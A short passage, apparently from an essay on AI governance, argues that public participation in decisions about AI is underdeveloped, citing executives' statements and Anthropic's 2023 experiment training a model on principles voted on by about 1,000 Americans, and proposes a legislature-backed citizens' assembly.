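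Public participation is the least developed of these remedies. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that a handful of entities must not control it. Neither proposed a way for the public to overrule a company. OpenAI has argued that releasing models early brings people into the conversation, but using a product doesn't give people a vote on it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced that model, but Anthropic chose the question and was free to ignore the answer. A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI would have more authority if a legislature set it up and promised to vote on its recommendations.
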